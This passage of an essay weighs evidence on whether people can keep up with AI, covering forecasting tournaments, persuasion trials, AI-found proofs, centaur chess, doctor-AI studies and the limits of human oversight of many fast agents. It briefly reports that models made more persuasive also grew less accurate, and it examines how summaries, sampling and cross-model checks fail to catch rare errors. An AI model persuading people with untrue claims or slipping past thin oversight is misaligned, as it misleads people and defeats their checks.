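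But people enter the Cup as individuals, and many answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 37th out of 551 in the summer of 2025, and also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. So everyone who beat the bot had answered that many, while most of those it beat had not. A high place in the Cup therefore depends partly on patience, and a lack of patience is one of the human weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how to count.

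*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time, so this was a tie. Four of the ten professionals did better than every bot. The bots had improved greatly, from 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 behind in the spring of 2026. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is roughly like giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% instead of 50%.

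The tie fits the prediction, though not all the questions were geopolitical; one from the spring was about how many cars Tesla would deliver. The tie also counts against the idea that speed and memory alone are decisive. The bots could read far more news than ten people, and much faster, but this gave them no lead. Combining more bots didn't help either, as a team of all 274 was 12 points behind the professionals.

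However, the tie doesn't show that either team was near the limit. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several years while AI improves at other things, that would be good evidence for a limit. But if the bots keep gaining at the rate of the past year, Narayanan and Kapoor will soon be wrong.

ForecastBench, another test, is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie between AI and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI kept improving. On some questions, forecasters could also see the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) found that of 527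 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably did better. Two forecasters who mostly copy the same price will get similar scores, even if one of them understands politics much better than the other.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a roughly 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than top humans. The evidence against this is a 2010 study in which prediction markets did only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports and film revenues. Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. On world events, top forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty, relative to guessing, as the markets in that study did for sports.

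Alexander then considers an event that will happen but that a good prediction market gives a 50% chance. He guesses, based on past improvements in forecasting and chess, that the best possible AI would on average give it a chance of between 54% and 62%. He admits that these are rough guesses, but they suggest that an AI could forecast somewhat better than people and that irreducible error would rule out a dramatic improvement.

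A small improvement can be decisive if someone can use it often enough. A trader who is right 54% of the time at even odds has only a slight advantage on any single bet, but after 1,000 independent bets of the same size, the trader has a more than 99% chance of being ahead. A government deciding whether to prepare for one particular war gets much less from the same improvement, because it faces the decision only once.

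### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had been more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups were trained, so inexperience can't explain the results.

It still doesn't contradict the exact prediction, because changing an opinion usually does a person no harm and giving to charity isn't clearly against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point about an earlier experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, noting that people often donate voluntarily. In a direct test, the AI would have to try to persuade people to do something that really harms them, such as giving their savings to a stranger, and researchers could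 not ethically let it succeed.

But the donations undermine the reason for the prediction. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have raised nearly three times as much. The limit might be closer when the request is harmful, because people resist more, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't show this.

Speed and recall may explain part of AI's success at persuasion. In a 2025 study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. A model can produce a dozen relevant claims in seconds, while even a debate champion has to remember them. The claims don't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

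### Proofs need no experiments

Pure mathematics largely avoids both limits. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, a proof doesn't depend on luck, and a computer can check one quickly. Amdahl's law therefore allows much larger gains than in biology.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating that total is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error in counting the primes below a number never grows much faster than the number's square root. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Alpöge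 published it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. People can't read it, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that move every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*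 (December 2026).

Both results show that much more was possible than mathematicians had achieved. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists a separate proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, which people produced without AI and announced on the same day. If that proof is correct, people were much closer to the answer than Claude's success suggests.

It is harder to say whether Claude succeeded through speed, memory or better ideas. Speed must have helped with the Riemann proof, which is 250,000 pages long, or about 100 million tokens at 400 tokens a page. One copy of Claude Fable 5.1 could write that much in 19 days, while a typist would need about ten years of full-time work. Working memory can't be the whole explanation, because a context window of a million tokens would hold only about 1% of the proof. Claude must have worked on it in parts, as people did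 when they classified the finite simple groups.

The total amount of thinking alone might explain the result. If 50 mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis full-time since 1859, they would have spent about 17 million hours on it. A thousand copies of a model that thinks 14 times as fast as a person would do more than that in two months. The copies could have found the proof without being cleverer than the mathematicians, if they shared their results well and didn't all make the same mistakes.

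A short proof can take a very long search to find. The five-page paper therefore doesn't establish that better ideas matter more than speed or memory, even though any expert could hold its main steps in mind and write it out in a day. Someone who tries a million constructions and publishes the one that works may look like a genius, because the paper leaves out the failed attempts. It also doesn't show whether the winning idea came from remembering an obscure theorem at the right moment.

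Some evidence suggests that speed alone was not enough. The leading models of 2023 wrote about as fast as GPT-6 Astra does, but nobody got a proof like these from them by running more copies. But later models had both larger context windows and better training, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory or better ideas made the difference. A better experiment would give the model that solved the invariant subspace problem only as much thinking time as a mathematician gets in a career, with a small context window and no library. If it still found the counterexample, speed and memory would not be the main reasons for its success.

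## Whether people keep up by using AI as a tool

When a mathematician finds a proof with Claude, you could call it the work of a person with an unusually good tool. If AI counts as a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it should, people can always match the AI by copying its answer. It is less certain that they can improve on it, and they sometimes make it worse when they try.

### Chess

The year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Teams of people and programs, often called centaurs, later met in online tournaments that allowed any kind of help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs won one of these with three ordinary computers. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher and also had computers. A player rated 1,000 points lower would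 normally score about 0.3% of the available points, so the amateurs must have made up the difference with a skill other than chess, presumably using their programs well.

*Modeling the Centaur*, a later study, says that centaurs outperformed the best people and the best programs between 2005 and 2008. Their lead was not clear on every measure. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan compared 850 tournament performances by centaurs with about as many by programs from the same years. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the moves of a stronger program from 2013, but slightly fewer than half of the performances with the lowest average error.

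The centaurs' lead did not last. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a program running on 32 processors outperformed the human players in qualifying for the sixth tournament of the series. In a 2017 tournament, a program came first and the best centaur third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person's job had mostly been to choose between programs when they disagreed. A program can now do that too, and one that combined up to ten AI systems played better than AlphaZero alone.

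People had their best chance of keeping up in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game in which the programs of the time recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame would have been a draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

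Edwards won the 32nd world championship but says that such discoveries have become very rare. One of his two wins in the final came from an opponent's clerical error. The share of draws rose from 75% in the 25th final to 93% in the 30th, according to the American league CCLA, and ten players shared the title in the 33rd. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

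Chess players who use programs keep up, since they rarely lose to anyone. But chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a player can get this result by copying a strong program's moves. Even copying takes time, and in a game that gives each player three minutes, someone who needs three seconds to relay each move would use two minutes that way by move 40.

### When a person makes the answer worse

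In most work, unlike chess, people are still better than AI at some things. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

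Vaccaro and her co-authors describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, which alone was right 73% of the time. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

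We can estimate how good that judgement has to be. If the errors of people and AI are independent, they disagree about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI is right in 69% of those disagreements. People therefore have to pick the right side in more than 69% of disagreements to improve on the AI, and those in the experiment did so in only about 60%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same people would have to pick the right side in more than 94%. So a better AI is harder for equally skilled people to improve on.

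These experiments mostly used AI from before ChatGPT, but the pattern has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only a small part of the data included AI working alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, though this may be due to other differences between the experiments.

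People using AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people answering questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. In a second dataset, people who got the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong.

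People may also need feedback on whether the AI's advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that results were better when people got feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. An auditor who never learns which flagged payments were really errors has little chance of learning when to overrule the AI.

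### Doctors

Medicine has some of the best recent evidence, because researchers have repeatedly given doctors and AI the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a better way of combining doctors and AI. The AI set out where its diagnosis and the doctor's agreed and differed, and commented on both. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors using it. The doctors had caught up with the AI, but they showed no sign of doing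 better than it did alone.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, was again ahead in a trial of 101 American doctors, reported in the 2026 update of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The AI helped the doctors, but those using it still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and often left out its useful suggestions. Had they included these, the combined answers would have been better than either the doctors' or the AI's. This shows that doctors still know things the AI misses, but the calculation was made with hindsight, and in practice doctors would have to tell the useful suggestions from the harmful ones.

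Expertise still matters when everyone has the same AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised senior doctors' accuracy from 59% to 83% and less senior doctors' accuracy from 42% to 69%. If all the doctors had copied the AI, both groups would have scored the same.

It is harder to tell what doctors contribute in daily practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled while patients' death rate stayed the same. That is reassuring about the arrangement overall,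 but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Forecasting, programming and mathematics

A person can improve an AI's forecast without knowing which of them is right. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, a person says 60% and an AI says 80%. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), but their average is exactly right and has an expected score of 0.21. Averaging helps only if they make different mistakes. In a 2024 experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that using an AI assistant made people's forecasts about a quarter more accurate. But the participants were mostly ordinary forecasters, who had more room to improve than the professionals who tied with the bots in 2026.

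Programmers have found it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR's 2025 trial gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR had trouble repeating the trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI now helps, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement, since the developers in the first trial were so wrong about their own speed.

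In mathematics, people's work has partly moved from finding proofs to choosing problems and explaining results. After an AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, several mathematicians wrote a paper to make sense of the disproof. They could do this for one important result, but Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

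### Five tokens a second

At 240 words a minute, a person reads four words a second, or a little over five tokens. A thousand agents that each write 100 tokens a second produce 100,000:

100,000 ÷ 5.33 ≈ 18,750

The agents write almost 19,000 times as fast as the person reads. Reading what they write in 24 hours would take about 56,000 people a full eight-hour working day.

Much of this text is reasoning that nobody needs to read. But even if only one token in a hundred were worth reading, the agents would produce those tokens about 190 times as fast as one person could read them. A better model wouldn't solve this problem, and a faster one would make it worse.

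**Summaries** reduce the reading but leave things out. To keep up with all thousand agents, a person could read only one token for every 18,750 they wrote. At that rate, a summary of the 2,000 pages of accounts would be about 43 tokens, or 32 words. A summary that short could include the fact that pages 212 and 1,640 record the same payment, but only if the AI writing it has realised that this is what matters. Genewein and colleagues recommend reading their long report through an AI summary, but they also tell the AI which lists it must not shorten.

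Sampling lets people estimate how often the agents go wrong. If 1% of their results contain an error, a person who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are ten thousand results or ten million. But if only one of 100,000 payments is fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and her co-authors had AI agents screen 15,495 records, and they checked 30 papers at each step themselves. Even if all 30 had been right, the true error rate could plausibly have been almost 10%, or nearly 1,500 records at the screening step. They call their checks small, and they also had a model from a different family review the work. Two models that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors.

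Automatic checks can cover everything the agents produce. A program can confirm that every invoice has a signature and that the accounts add up, but it can't check for a problem nobody has thought of.

**Formal proofs** do the most to help people keep up. Reading the 250,000 pages of the Riemann proof at two minutes a page would take about four years of full-time work, and understanding them would take much longer. Lean can check every step instead. People then have to trust the checker and confirm that the very short statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis.

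That last step is much harder outside mathematics. Suppose an AI proves that a payment program never pays the same supplier the same amount twice in a month. The proof could be correct, and the program could still pay a supplier $480,000 twice if the supplier's name is spelled slightly differently the second time. No proof can show that the supplier delivered the goods. People who can't read everything must therefore take some things on trust, including unchecked facts about the world and the AI's judgement about what to leave out.

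### Brain implants

Deutsch told Patel that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. A direct connection to the brain might be one way to do this, but the connections that researchers have measured are slow. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported results from a woman who could no longer speak clearly. An implant let her produce 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary speech, and about a quarter of the words were wrong.

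It also carried information out of the brain, whereas someone supervising a thousand agents needs to take information in. No published implant delivers text to the brain as fast as the eyes do. A faster one might not help much, because reading speed seems to depend more on how quickly people understand words than on how quickly they see them. Even if an implant made someone read ten times as fast, the agents would still write almost 1,900 times faster than that person could read.

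### Three jobs for people

People who work with an AI can set the goal, add skill or check the result, and may stop being useful at one of these long before the others. In chess, they add almost no skill and can't check a program's moves without another program. The senior orthopaedic doctors still add skill. A mathematician using Lean can check that a theorem is the one they wanted proved, even if they can't find or follow its proof. People could still set the goal even after "human obsolescence", as Genewein and colleagues define it.

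The same is true of the company with the duplicate payment. One AI can find the error and another can confirm it. But the owners might want to sue the supplier, or to ask for the money back quietly and keep a good business partner. More intelligence doesn't settle the choice, because it depends on what the owners care about.

However, people may be needed to set the goal and still not keep up. A client decides whether to settle a lawsuit, but is worse at law than the lawyer and relies on the lawyer's account of the chances of winning. People also take time to decide. If the AI needs ten minutes for the analysis and its owners need a day to decide, a rival who lets a similar AI decide as soon as it finishes the analysis is about 145 times as fast. The owners can avoid most of the delay by giving instructions beforehand, as bidders do when they leave a maximum price with an auctioneer, but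 only for decisions they have foreseen.
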